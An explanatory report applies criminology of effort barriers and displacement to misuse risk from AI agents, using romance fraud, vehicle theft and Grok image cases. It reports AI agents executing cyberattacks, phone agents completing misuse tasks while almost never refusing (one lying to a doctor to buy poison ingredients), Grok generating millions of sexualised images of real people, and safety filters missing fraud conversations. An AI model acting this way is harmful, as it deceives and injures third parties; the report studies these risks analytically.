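# How removing human effort from harm pathways changes misuse risk from agentic AI

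## Effort as a barrier to crime, and what an AI agent takes over

An effort barrier is anything that makes an offence require time, labour, skill, money or other people's cooperation. Criminologists have studied such barriers since the 1970s, mainly as part of situational crime prevention, which reduces crime by changing the immediate circumstances of an offence, for example by making it harder to commit, rather than by changing offenders. Effort barriers are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to take many steps towards a goal with little human direction. Someone who uses an agent to cause harm can hand over work that they would otherwise have had to do themselves, learn to do or pay for.

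### An ordinary fraud, step by step

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends a stranger online, spends weeks or months winning their trust, and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked into the job. In outline, the fraud has five steps, with the work divided among them as follows.

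| Step | Without AI | With a chatbot | With an AI agent (evidence to 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find targets | Junior staff | Junior staff | The agent, according to early reports |
| Make contact | Junior staff | Junior staff, some using AI-written greetings | The agent, according to early reports |
| Persuade | Junior staff | Junior staff, pasting in AI drafts | The agent, so far only in an experiment |
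| Collect | Senior staff | Senior staff | Senior staff |
| Hide the money | Senior staff | Senior staff | Senior staff |

Most of the labour goes into the first three steps. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff contacted victims and gained their trust. The remaining 13% ran the division, took over each victim once trust was established, and handled the money laundering and technology. The 87% figure comes from that division alone, though interviewees from other places described the same handover.

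Chatbots had already changed the junior jobs by the time the interviews ended in 2025. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT daily. They used it to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies, which they then copied across by hand. A chatbot lets a worker write fluently in a language they do not speak, but it does not replace the worker.

An AI agent might take over the work of keeping up a long scam conversation. Gressel and colleagues built an agent that exchanged text messages for a week with volunteers, each of whom was also chatting with a human partner and believed that both were people. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% complied with the agent's request and 18% with the human's. There were only 22 volunteers, so those figures represent about ten people and four. The human partners also had six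 hours of training rather than months of practice, and installing an app is a much smaller request than handing over one's savings. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents persuade better than professional fraudsters, but much stronger evidence that an agent can sustain a conversation for a week without a person writing its messages.

As of 2025 the researchers had heard of no operation that had fully automated the trust-building, let alone the whole fraud. Insiders said the main reason was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to the models. That price gap is not a very durable barrier, since the price of access was falling.

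Criminologists call a sequence like the one in the table a crime script. It lists the steps an offence requires, from preparation to enjoying the proceeds. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Cornish took the idea from cognitive science, where the standard example was what people know about eating in a restaurant (enter, wait for a table, order, eat, pay, leave). A crime script likewise has scenes, roles and props. Crime scripts are useful in practice because an offence can fail at any scene, including the mundane ones at the start and end that investigators tend to skip. Cornish insisted that scripts be specific, because stealing a car for a joyride and stealing one for export involve different obstacles, and a measure that stops one may not affect the other. For the same reason, any claim that AI "helps with fraud" should specify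 which fraud and which step.

### Where situational crime prevention came from

During the 1960s and 1970s, the British government employed its own criminologists at the Home Office Research Unit, and the approach grew out of their studies of how young offenders were treated. They noticed that whether a boy ran away from a training school depended more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. If opportunity mattered that much to running away, it might also matter to everyday crime.

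*Crime As Opportunity*, by Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues, made that case in print in 1976, with studies of steering locks and of vandalism on buses. It borrowed an idea from earlier writers on delinquency, that people follow "a kind of economy of effort" in the rest of their lives and give up on things that become too difficult, so the same should be true of crime. It was poorly received. Clarke recalled in a 2012 retrospective that the first reviewer compared the idea to playing with one's toes and predicted that it would not catch on.

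The approach caught on, and Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, gave it the definition that later writers use. Situational measures target highly specific forms of crime by managing, designing or manipulating the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They increase the effort or risk of an offence, or reduce its rewards and the excuses for it, "as judged by a wide range of offenders". The offenders' judgement matters because a barrier works only through how they perceive it.

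The definition is based on a theory of offenders called the rational choice perspective. According to this theory, people offend to get ordinary things, such as money, status or excitement, and they choose how to get them under limits of time, ability and information. These choices count as rational even if they are rudimentary and involve no calculation. Clarke and Cornish also separate the decision to become involved in a kind of crime, which may stretch over a long period, from the decision to commit a particular offence, which usually takes much less time and depends on immediate circumstances. Effort can affect both decisions. The prospect of months of typing may put someone off fraud altogether, and a tedious target may put a practised fraudster off that one victim.

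According to the theory, anyone has some chance of offending in the right circumstances, so there is no sharp division between criminals and everyone else. The theory therefore allows for marginal offenders, people who do not offend now but would if it took slightly less effort.

### Twenty-five techniques, five of them about effort

Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, sorted situational crime prevention measures into 25 techniques in five groups: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations, and remove excuses. The group on provocations was a reply to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that situations can create a wish to offend as well as an opportunity. Cornish and Clarke accepted this with reservations, doubting that it applied to many serious offenders. They listed effort first, and wrote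 that the order of the groups gave some indication of what they thought mattered most.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, a one-page chart of the scheme, lists five techniques under effort:

- target hardening, such as steering locks and anti-robbery screens
- controlling access to facilities, such as entry phones and baggage screening
- screening exits, such as merchandise tags and tickets that passengers need in order to leave
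- deflecting offenders, such as street closures and spreading out pubs
- controlling tools and weapons, such as disabling stolen phones

Effort is what it takes to carry out the offence, such as the weeks of messages in the romance fraud. Risk is the prospect of getting caught, for example in a police raid. Reward is what the offence yields, which in this case is the victim's savings. A provocation is something in the situation that prompts a person to offend. An excuse is whatever lets them think the offence is acceptable, as when a worker reasons that the victim is rich and will not miss the money.

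Actual measures rarely fit only one group. A stronger lock takes longer to defeat, and a thief who spends longer at the door is more likely to be seen; Clarke noted this overlap himself. In 1997 he explained exit screening as a way of raising the likelihood of detection, but in 2003 it was listed under effort. Cornish and Clarke admit that the same feature of a situation can mean different things to different offenders, which makes it hard to establish why a measure worked. Explanations of the offender's choice can also leave out effort entirely. The College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* (2022), guidance for British police, describes that choice as maximising reward and minimising risk, although it then lists "increasing the effort" as the first of the five groups.

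The overlap between effort and risk makes it hard to isolate the effect of an AI agent taking over the work. Gressel and colleagues point out that a fraud run by software has no crowded compound for the police to raid. Such a fraud needs less labour and carries less risk, so if more people took it up, the reduced effort would explain only part of the increase.

The older findings are also hard to apply to online crime. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, found rigorous experiments for only one online measure, the warning banner, which is a short message telling intruders that someone is watching or that their conduct is illegal. Banners raise the perceived risk of a crime and remove excuses for it, but they don't increase the effort it takes.

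### Advice and action

AI can lower effort through assistance, where it advises a person who then acts, or through execution, where it carries out the steps itself. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that attackers used AI "not just as an advisor, but to execute the cyberattacks themselves". They had roughly thirty targets and got into a few, according to a longer extract reproduced in *AI as Cyberattacker* by the security writer Bruce Schneier. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such a group presumably has capable staff, so the case shows an agent doing skilled people's work for them but does not show one making up for skill that its users lacked.

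The distinction between advice and execution matters because someone with excellent instructions still has to find the time, practise, perhaps recruit help, and go through with the crime, and can give up at any of those points. Cornish, drawing on psychology, separated "knowing that" from "knowing how", which comes only with practice. Advice supplies the first. An AI agent that carries out steps can make both kinds of knowledge unnecessary for those steps, and it removes human decision points, the moments when an operation cannot continue until a person decides or acts. Advice and execution also differ in scale, because a well-advised fraudster can still hold only a limited number of conversations in a day.

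By 2026 there was direct evidence that agents carry out such steps. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) reports tests in which researchers gave five phone-operating agents misuse tasks in live apps and intercepted the final action. Four of the five completed at least 78% of these tasks and almost never refused, and online fraud was among the easiest categories. Success rates on the benchmark overall were lower, at 53.5% for the best model. Because the final action was intercepted, nobody lost money, and completing a task did not amount to completing a crime. But the researchers counted actions, whereas much of the earlier work on misuse had counted harmful text.

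The safeguards developers built for AI advice also work less well when the AI carries out tasks itself. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request, and far less well when harm emerges from a long series of actions that each look innocent. For example, when Gressel and colleagues ran romance fraud conversations through popular safety filters, the filters flagged none of them, since most of the messages are friendly.

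Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, reviews a division of AI crime into crimes with AI, against AI and by AI, and urges criminologists to stop treating AI purely as a tool. In misuse, the agent is still like a tool in that a person supplies the harmful aim, so the agent is not the criminal. The comparison fits less well for the labour, some of which the agent takes over.

### Uplift, and what effort consists of

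Uplift is the increase in harm, or in the ability to cause it, compared with what the same people could do without the AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, writes the side of this that concerns ability as

$$C_{\text{user,eff}} = f_{\text{amp}}(C_{\text{user}}, C_{\text{AI}}, X)$$

where the user's effective capability depends on what the user can do unaided, on what the AI can do, and on X, the outside access available to them. The formula is a sketch with no numbers behind it, and it does not assume that AI always helps. Its main use is as a reminder that a claim of uplift needs a stated baseline. Give the same agent to a syndicate with 300 staff and to one person with a laptop. The syndicate could already run the fraud, so it gains mostly in cost. The lone person could not have run it on anything like that scale, and may gain a great deal,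 provided that they can also collect and hide the money.

Because of that proviso, effort has to be divided into its components. Agents most plainly replace labour and time. Another component is skill, such as knowing what to say to a wavering victim or how to keep a false identity consistent for two months. Effort also includes accomplices, whom an offender must find, pay and trust, and who may refuse or talk. Hesitation is a fourth component, because slow work gives people time for second thoughts. The last is access to money, identities and materials, which an agent cannot produce simply by working harder.

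In his 2012 retrospective, Clarke asked whether opportunity causes crime or only determines when and where it happens. If opportunity is a cause, removing it reduces crime; otherwise offenders go elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. AI agents raise the same question in reverse, because they remove some of the effort that crime takes, and this could have three results. First, a syndicate might replace its typists with agents and deceive the same number of people as before. The victims would lose what they would have lost anyway, but the syndicate would spend less and fewer captive workers would sit at the keyboards. Second, offenders might switch to this crime from another, which would move the harm and perhaps increase or reduce it. Third, there might be more offences, because existing fraudsters take on more victims or because people whom the effort had deterred start offending.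 A simple count of frauds committed with AI agents would rise in all three cases, so it cannot show how much of the harm is additional, meaning that it would not otherwise have happened.

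## What happens to offending when effort rises or falls

The best evidence on additional harm comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control makes an offence easier or harder for some targets, places or years but not others. The unaffected ones show roughly what would have happened anyway. In the classic cases, the offence took more effort after the event. AI agents reduce effort, and the evidence for that direction comes from two recent episodes: a surge in car thefts in the United States and a surge in sexualised images on the social network X.

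### When effort went up

Criminologists often begin with a non-criminal case, the fall in suicides as Britain's domestic gas supply gradually stopped being poisonous in the 1960s and early 1970s. The gas was changed for reasons of cost unrelated to preventing deaths. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

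Those figures imply that about 3,430 people died by other means in 1963 and no more than 3,693 in 1975. Even if all of the extra 260 or so would otherwise have used gas, nearly nine in ten of the gas deaths were not replaced by deaths from other methods. This assumes that deaths by other means would not have fallen anyway, which is reasonable given the rising trend elsewhere in Europe, though other countries are only a rough comparison. In a follow-up the next year, Clarke and Mayhew looked at Scotland and the Netherlands, where the same change had a smaller effect on the total. They thought that a growing tendency to suicide had masked the effect there, but they could not rule out from their evidence that people had turned to other methods.

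In the gas case, access to materials was the component of effort that changed. Nobody faced a greater risk of arrest, and nobody advertised the change as prevention, so the case is unusually free of those two confounders.

The German motorcycle case has clearer timing but is a less clean test. West Germany required motorcyclists to wear helmets from 1976, but only introduced on-the-spot fines for riders without them in August 1980. *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement* (Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott, 1989) tracks recorded thefts per 1,000 registered motorcycles from 1972 to 1986. The unenforced rule had no visible effect on thefts. After the fines began, the theft rate fell every year, and by 1986 it was below 40% of its 1980 level, with about 100,000 fewer thefts. All other forms of theft combined rose by 21% over the same period. Motorcycle thefts had also fallen after helmet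 laws elsewhere. In London, recorded thefts fell by 24% in a year, from 5,280 to 3,997.

A thief now had to bring a helmet, which is cheap but takes a little planning. Without one he was conspicuous, and the police had a reason to stop him. The timing suggests that this new risk accounted for most of the effect. While owners could ride bareheaded without penalty, a bareheaded thief presumably looked like anybody else. The case therefore shows that a small inconvenience can prevent many thefts when it is tied to a risk of being noticed, but it is much weaker evidence about inconvenience alone.

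An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a car from starting without its key. European Union law made it compulsory in new cars from October 1998, so whether a car had one depended mainly on its year of manufacture, and hardly at all on how worried its owner was about theft. Van Ours and Vollaard (2013), in *The Engine Immobilizer*, used this to compare theft rates for cars built after the device became standard with those for earlier cars of the same model. They studied 24 models in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008, and adjusted for the car's age and the calendar year.

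In an earlier version of the study, having an engine immobiliser cut a car's theft risk by 72%. Some thieves switched to cars without one, raising the risk for those cars by about 26%, which left a net fall of 46%. A second method of calculation gave 50%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (*Economic Journal*, 2016), lowered the net figure to 40%, which is the better estimate to use. That amounts to one theft averted for every 34 cars fitted, at a cost of €50 a car.

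Here the main components were skill and time. The technique that many thieves had relied on no longer worked, and the remaining methods took longer and needed more preparation. Risk rose in this case too, as a by-product of the slower methods. About ten years later thieves found a technical way round the device, but it required knowledge that occasional thieves were unlikely to have.

### When effort went down: Hyundai and Kia

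The United States had no law requiring immobilisers. They were standard on 26% of Hyundai and Kia series in the 2015 model year, compared with 96% of other makers' series, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024), an analysis of insurance claims. Yet in 2019, theft claims for the two brands were close to the national average, although many of the vulnerable cars had been on the road for years.

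In 2021, teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing Hyundais and Kias with a simple technique, and thefts of the two makes there rose by more than 2,500%. The videos became popular across the country in June 2022. In *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, Rollins (2024) used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in thefts of Hyundais and Kias with the change in thefts of all other cars in 60 large cities. Thefts in the two groups had moved in parallel until June 2022. Over the next 15 months, thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose by a factor of 7.55 relative to other cars, or from about 10 a month in a typical city to about 75. Rollins estimated that there were 64,000 extra thefts in total, excluding Los Angeles, Denver and Milwaukee, where thieves had learned the technique earlier.

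Thefts of other makes did not fall, which suggests that these thefts were additional and that car thieves had not just switched brands. Rollins also compared 825 police departments by how many Facebook friendships linked their areas to Milwaukee, assuming that people with friends there were more likely to see the videos. In the first six months, vehicle thefts rose 22% more in the well-connected areas than in the rest, and arrests for vehicle theft rose 16% more. There is no sign that thieves gave up other crimes to steal Hyundais. Violent crime and drug crime did not change, and vandalism rose a little, probably from failed attempts to steal cars.

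Rollins states that popular videos both taught the technique and raised the attention that a new video could earn. Fortune (2023) reported that police called the thefts "performance crime", and that criminologists warned against blaming teenagers for too much of a rise in thefts that had begun during the pandemic. Comparing Hyundais and Kias with other makes removes the general rise from the estimate, but it cannot separate the effect of learning the technique from the effect of seeking attention.

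By the second half of 2023, theft claims for the two brands were 11 times their level in the first half of 2020, according to Highway Loss Data Institute figures reported by Automotive Dive. From February 2023, the manufacturers made theft harder again by offering a software update that keeps a locked car from starting without its key. The institute compared updated cars with eligible cars that lacked the update, adjusting for model, location and driver. It first estimated, from 2023 data, that updated cars had 53% fewer theft claims. A year later, the Highway Loss Data Institute (2025) put the reduction at 46%, and at 52% for thefts of the whole vehicle.

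Owners chose whether to get the update, so some of that gap may exist because more careful owners were more likely to get it. Claims for cars without the update were also falling, perhaps because thieves had begun to avoid the brands altogether. If so, the comparison understates the benefit. The update came with a window sticker warning thieves, so it raised the effort they expected as well as the effort they faced.

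Some thieves evidently missed the sticker. Vandalism claims were 50% higher for updated cars than for the others, which the institute attributes to thieves breaking in and then failing to steal the car. If offenders discover a barrier only at the last step, it stops the theft but does not deter them from trying.

### When effort went down: Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. It answers users publicly from an account on X, and during December 2025 more and more of them asked it to undress people in photographs. Late that month X added a button for editing images, according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

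*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, *New York Times*, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a fourteenfold rise.

Estimates of how many of these images were sexualised vary. The *Times* used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised. The group found 12,995 such images in the sample, which scales up to about 3 million out of a total of 4.6 million, according to its working as reproduced by The Decoder.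 Its figure includes men and children, and its estimate of more than 23,000 images of children rests on 101 in the sample. It also counted pictures of people in swimwear, so the 3 million is not a count of crimes. Some of the people shown may have requested the images themselves, though *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the French non-profit AI Forensics, found that 95% of the posts addressed to Grok were replies to other people's posts.

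Grok users only had to write a short public request. Before such tools existed, a person without the skill to make these images had to learn it or find someone willing to help, and help was scarce. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined an online forum where only 62 of 17,702 requests to generate such images received a response, though this count would miss any requests that users fulfilled in private chats. Grok removed the need for skill, labour and a willing helper. This was execution in the previous section's terms, although it involved only a single step and a chatbot rather than an agent.

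Publicity also changed, and probably mattered a great deal. Users were already making such requests before 31 December, and making them was hardly more difficult then. On that day, the platform's owner gave a demonstration, treated as a joke, that showed millions of people this was possible and perhaps acceptable. The fourteenfold rise is therefore the combined effect of low effort and wide publicity. It also covers images of all kinds, because the *Times* did not classify the earlier ones.

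The restrictions came in stages. On 8 or 9 January (reports differ by a day), X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users. The feature had been free with daily limits, and the separate Grok app stayed free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Conger and colleagues wrote that the number of images fell significantly but gave no figure. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. As a rough estimate, the total would have dropped by 78% if those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed.

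A subscription costs money, but it also links a payment to a name. DW reported that xAI's purpose was to prevent anonymous users from abusing the tool, which means raising their risk of being identified. By then, regulators in several countries had opened investigations, and Musk had warned on 3 January that people who made illegal content would face consequences.

The content of the images also changed. AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in 53% of its sample from the last week of December, and in under 10% by 13 and 14 January. New refusals seem a likelier explanation than the payment requirement, since subscribers could still ask for anything. On about 15 January, X announced that the account would no longer make such images of real people for anyone. Grok's app and website remained open, and AI Forensics found that they produced far more explicit material than X ever had. Months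 later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such material was still there. The figures therefore show a fall only on X, and some users may have gone elsewhere. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) found that requests for such images on the message board 4chan rose after a US law against them, which may also reflect users moving between platforms.

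### Whether the effect runs both ways

Older findings, such as the estimate that an immobiliser prevents 72% of thefts, describe what happens when effort rises. The Hyundai and Kia case is the closest thing to a test of whether they also hold in reverse, because the effort needed to steal the same cars fell and then partly rose again. Thefts rose and then fell, so the direction of the effect holds in reverse, but its size and timing do not match as well.

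One reason is that the two changes affect different people. Added effort affects people who already offend, so the most it can do is prevent all of their offences. Reduced effort affects everyone who doesn't offend, a much larger group, and nobody knows how many of them would offend if it took slightly less effort. Researchers can learn almost nothing about these people from studying the effect of a new lock.

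Awareness also matters. Offenders meet a new barrier whether or not they have heard of it, as the vandalism claims show, but they can exploit an easier method only once they know it exists. The vulnerable Hyundais and Kias were easy to steal in 2019, yet thieves took them no more often than other cars. Thefts rose only after the videos showed how to do it. Similarly, an AI agent that could carry out most of a fraud might have little effect until somebody popular shows how to use it, and then offending could rise suddenly.

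Knowledge also tends to persist once it has spread. In December 2024, theft claims were about five per 1,000 insured vehicle years for Hyundai and six for Kia, well below their peak but still clearly above where they had started. The national average had stayed under three. Low uptake of the update explains part of the remaining excess, since only 41% of the eligible Hyundais in the institute's data had received it. But people still knew the technique, and cars without the update remained as easy to steal as before.

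### Casual and committed offenders

If marginal offenders account for these results, casual offenders should respond more to changes in effort than committed ones. All three vehicle cases fit that prediction, though none of the studies observed offenders directly.

Mayhew and colleagues argued that a professional motorcycle thief would buy a helmet, "a new tool of his trade", while a joyrider or someone who had missed the last bus would not have one to hand. They had no data on why people stole motorcycles. They inferred from the size of the fall that perhaps most thefts had been casual, which is plausible but assumes that casual thieves accounted for the fall. Van Ours and Vollaard also expected professionals to be better able to get round the immobiliser.

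The arrest figures in Rollins's study are stronger evidence. In the cities with close ties to Milwaukee, vehicle theft arrests rose by 33% more than elsewhere among people aged 18 to 25, and by 13% more among those aged 26 to 30. There was no effect among people aged 31 to 35, although all three groups had similar arrest rates for this crime before the videos spread. If the videos had mainly helped established thieves work faster, the increase should have been more even across ages. However, age is only a proxy for commitment to crime, and young men also watch more videos and take more risks, as Rollins acknowledges.

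Committed offenders may respond differently. They have already decided to offend, so less effort cannot recruit them, but it can let them commit more offences or more ambitious ones. None of these studies followed individuals, so they cannot show how much of a rise came from new offenders and how much from existing offenders working faster. This difference matters a lot for AI agents because the two groups start with very different resources.

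### Offenders who are not after gain

All of this relies on the rational choice perspective, which faces an old objection. Mayhew and colleagues noted that most criminologists of their time treated crime as the expression of some deep psychological or social malaise, which would lead to one offence or another whatever the obstacles. On that view, effort may matter to thieves and fraudsters but not to people who offend out of rage, for a thrill, or for a cause. A man who wants to humiliate his former partner, or to attack people in the name of an ideology, would not weigh hours of work against a return, so making the act a little easier should change nothing.

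Clarke and Mayhew answered with the gas case. Few acts have a deeper motive than suicide, yet the number of deaths fell by a third when one means became unavailable. They concluded that people take this step when their restraints are weak and a means is available that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. Obstacles therefore matter even to people with a strong motive. The two recent cases support this. Rollins found little sign that the new car thieves wanted money, and much of what Grok's users made seems to have been meant to amuse or degrade rather than to make money. Both groups responded far more strongly to a fall in effort than the profit-seeking thieves in any study in this section.

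But if defenders of rational choice theory count excitement, revenge and status as purposes, every offence is rational and the theory rules nothing out. The narrower claim worth defending is that people with these motives offend more when offending takes less effort. The evidence supports this for expressive offenders, at least the impulsive ones.

We can infer very little about ideological offenders from these cases. People who spend months preparing an attack are not deterred by the work, but others may have been, and they do not appear in crime statistics. Even if effort does not deter ideological offenders, it can still limit what they complete. In that case, an agent that took over the work would raise their chances of success rather than the number of people who try.

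### The elasticity of offending

An estimate of how much harm AI agents add needs a number that connects effort to offences. Economists would use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity for each percentage change in another:

$$E = \frac{\text{percentage change in offences}}{\text{percentage change in effort}}$$

If a 10% cut in effort led to 5% more offences, the elasticity would be −0.5. The sign is negative because the two move in opposite directions. For large changes the simple formula misbehaves. Suppose that halving the effort doubles the offences, and restoring the effort halves them again. The formula gives 100/−50, or −2, on the way down and −50/100, or −0.5, on the way back, for what is the same relationship. Logarithms remove the discrepancy:

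$$E = \frac{\ln(O_1/O_0)}{\ln(e_1/e_0)}$$

where O stands for offences and e for effort, before (0) and after (1) the change. In the example this gives −1 in both directions.

The studies measure how much offending changed, but none measures how much effort changed. Van Ours and Vollaard wrote that the remaining ways to steal a car took more time, effort and risk, but did not measure how much more. Rollins did not estimate how hard it had been to steal a Hyundai before the videos. Calculating an elasticity of offending with respect to effort therefore requires assuming a change in effort, and the result depends heavily on that assumption.

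| Case | Offences after, as a multiple of before | Elasticity if effort changed twofold | Elasticity if effort changed tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| German motorcycle thefts after fines | 0.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Dutch cars fitted with an immobiliser | 0.28 | −1.8 | −0.6 |
| US Hyundai and Kia thefts after the videos | 7.55 | −2.9 | −0.9 |
| All images posted by Grok | 14 | −3.8 | −1.1 |

The cases with reduced effort have the larger values in both columns, but this doesn't show that offending responds more to reductions than to increases. Both of those cases received enormous publicity, and the calculation attributes all of the publicity's influence to effort. It also attributes to effort the effect of the risk that German thieves ran by riding without helmets. The values also depend on how the offence is defined. A thief who switches from a protected car to an unprotected one counts as a full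 response in the second row but as no response in the total for car theft.

The published cases probably overstate how much offending typically responds to a change in effort. Criminologists and journalists notice these changes when offending jumps or collapses, and few papers cover changes that made no difference.

Above all, an elasticity is measured over a limited range of effort, and AI agents may move effort far outside any range that anyone has observed. If an agent cut the effort of some offence to a hundredth, an elasticity of −0.9 would imply about 60 times as many offences. An elasticity of −2.9, which the same car thefts would support equally well, would imply more than 600,000 times as many. Offences could not rise that far, because the supply of victims, or of ways to collect the money, would run out long before then. Another step of the crime script would become the bottleneck,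 and further savings on the easy steps would then add few completed offences.

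## Whether offenders move elsewhere

A thief who is stopped by an immobiliser may give up or steal a different car. Stealing a different car is an example of displacement, and the more displacement there is, the less harm a barrier prevents. Displacement also matters when a barrier falls, because some of the people who use the easier method will have switched from older ones.

### Why crime might move, and why it might not

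*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, lists five forms of displacement. Burglars who face a new obstacle might go to another street, wait for another time of day, choose shops instead of houses, find a different way in, or take up another crime such as shoplifting. Guerette excludes cases where new offenders take the place of those who stopped, and calls that replacement. Displacement and replacement are easy to confuse because the crime count rises again in both cases.

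The older view, that crime comes from a lasting disposition or from social forces, implies a lot of displacement, because an offender blocked from one opportunity will look for another. The rational choice perspective predicts less, because the alternatives also take effort, carry risks and may bring smaller rewards. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the example of a casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket and is unlikely to travel to a distant one. Offenders also know only a limited range of places and techniques, and the less familiar an alternative is, the less likely they are to switch to it.

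The same theory allows for the opposite of displacement, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls outside the places or offences that a measure targeted. This can happen because offenders overestimate the measure's reach or decide that the whole area has become too much trouble.

### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), the most cited review, covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which contained 574 observations of whether crime had moved. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. For 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the crime displaced to nearby areas with the crime prevented. When displacement occurred, it tended to be smaller than the reduction, so the measures still did some good overall.

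The 26% is the share of tests that showed any displacement, not the share of prevented crime that moved. A burglary prevention project would count towards it whether a tenth of the prevented burglaries reappeared in the next street or all of them did.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks the results down by form, in a table whose rows add up to 572 observations.

| Possible move to another | Observations | Showed displacement | Showed diffusion of benefits |
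|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

In the breakdown, diffusion was more common than displacement only for moves to another place, which undermines the common summary that the two are equally likely. In the other four rows combined, 28% of the observations showed displacement and 17% showed diffusion. Each of those rows contains fewer observations than the row for place, and most of the evaluations were not designed to detect such moves. But those four rows are the relevant ones for AI, which is much more likely to change an offender's method or type of crime than where they offend.

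Later reviews mostly looked at places and found little displacement there. One review that the Center describes covered hot-spots policing, which concentrates police on the few streets with the most crime. Five of its studies checked for immediate displacement into the surrounding streets. None found a substantial amount, and four found possible diffusion of benefits to those streets. Larger reviews of policing since then have found the same pattern. These studies may have drawn their boundaries too tightly to detect displacement, so *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures covering larger areas. Its meta-analysis of 20 of them found that crime fell where the measures applied, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall.

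Two results from a review by CREST Research, a British centre that studies security threats, fit less well with the other evidence. The review covered work published up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that looked for it, or 55%. This figure is not comparable with the 26%, because the review counts a study as positive even if only one of its tests shows displacement. It also found diffusion in 30 of 33 studies, a rate so high that researchers may have tended to report on diffusion only once they had noticed it.

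Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, tested more intensive policing and city services in Bogotá. Crime fell modestly on the streets that received them, but in most cases it appeared to move to neighbouring streets, especially property crime. In the 2019 working paper, they could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2–3%. They also found suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell by about 5% across the city.

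### The weighted displacement quotient

To measure how much crime has moved, rather than whether any has, evaluators often use the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, introduced. It needs crime counts from before and after a measure in three areas: the response area R, where the measure applies, a buffer area D, where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area C, which shows the general trend. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives it as

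$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{D_a/C_a - D_b/C_b}{R_a/C_a - R_b/C_b}$$

where b stands for before and a for after. Dividing by the control area removes changes that were happening anyway. The bottom of the fraction is the effect on the response area, which is negative if the measure worked, and the top is the change in the buffer.

The quotient is positive if crime fell in both areas, which indicates diffusion of benefits. A value between 0 and −1 means that some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented. A value below −1 means that displacement outweighed the benefit.

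The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies the formula to a police project in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the response area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area:

$$\text{WDQ} = \frac{157/318 - 178/308}{110/318 - 207/308} = \frac{-0.084}{-0.326} \approx 0.26$$

For every four crimes the project prevented in the response area, there was about one fewer in the buffer. The guide's figure of 0.411 is an arithmetic error. If crime in the buffer had instead risen to 250, the quotient would have been −0.64, meaning that nearly two thirds of the prevented crime had moved into the buffer.

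The quotient doesn't include a margin of error, and chance alone could easily produce a fall from 178 to 157. The quotient also depends on choosing the right buffer. The surrounding streets are a sensible buffer for burglary, but if a romance fraudster loses access to one dating site, the buffer would have to include every other dating site and perhaps other kinds of fraud.

### Moves that went unseen, perhaps

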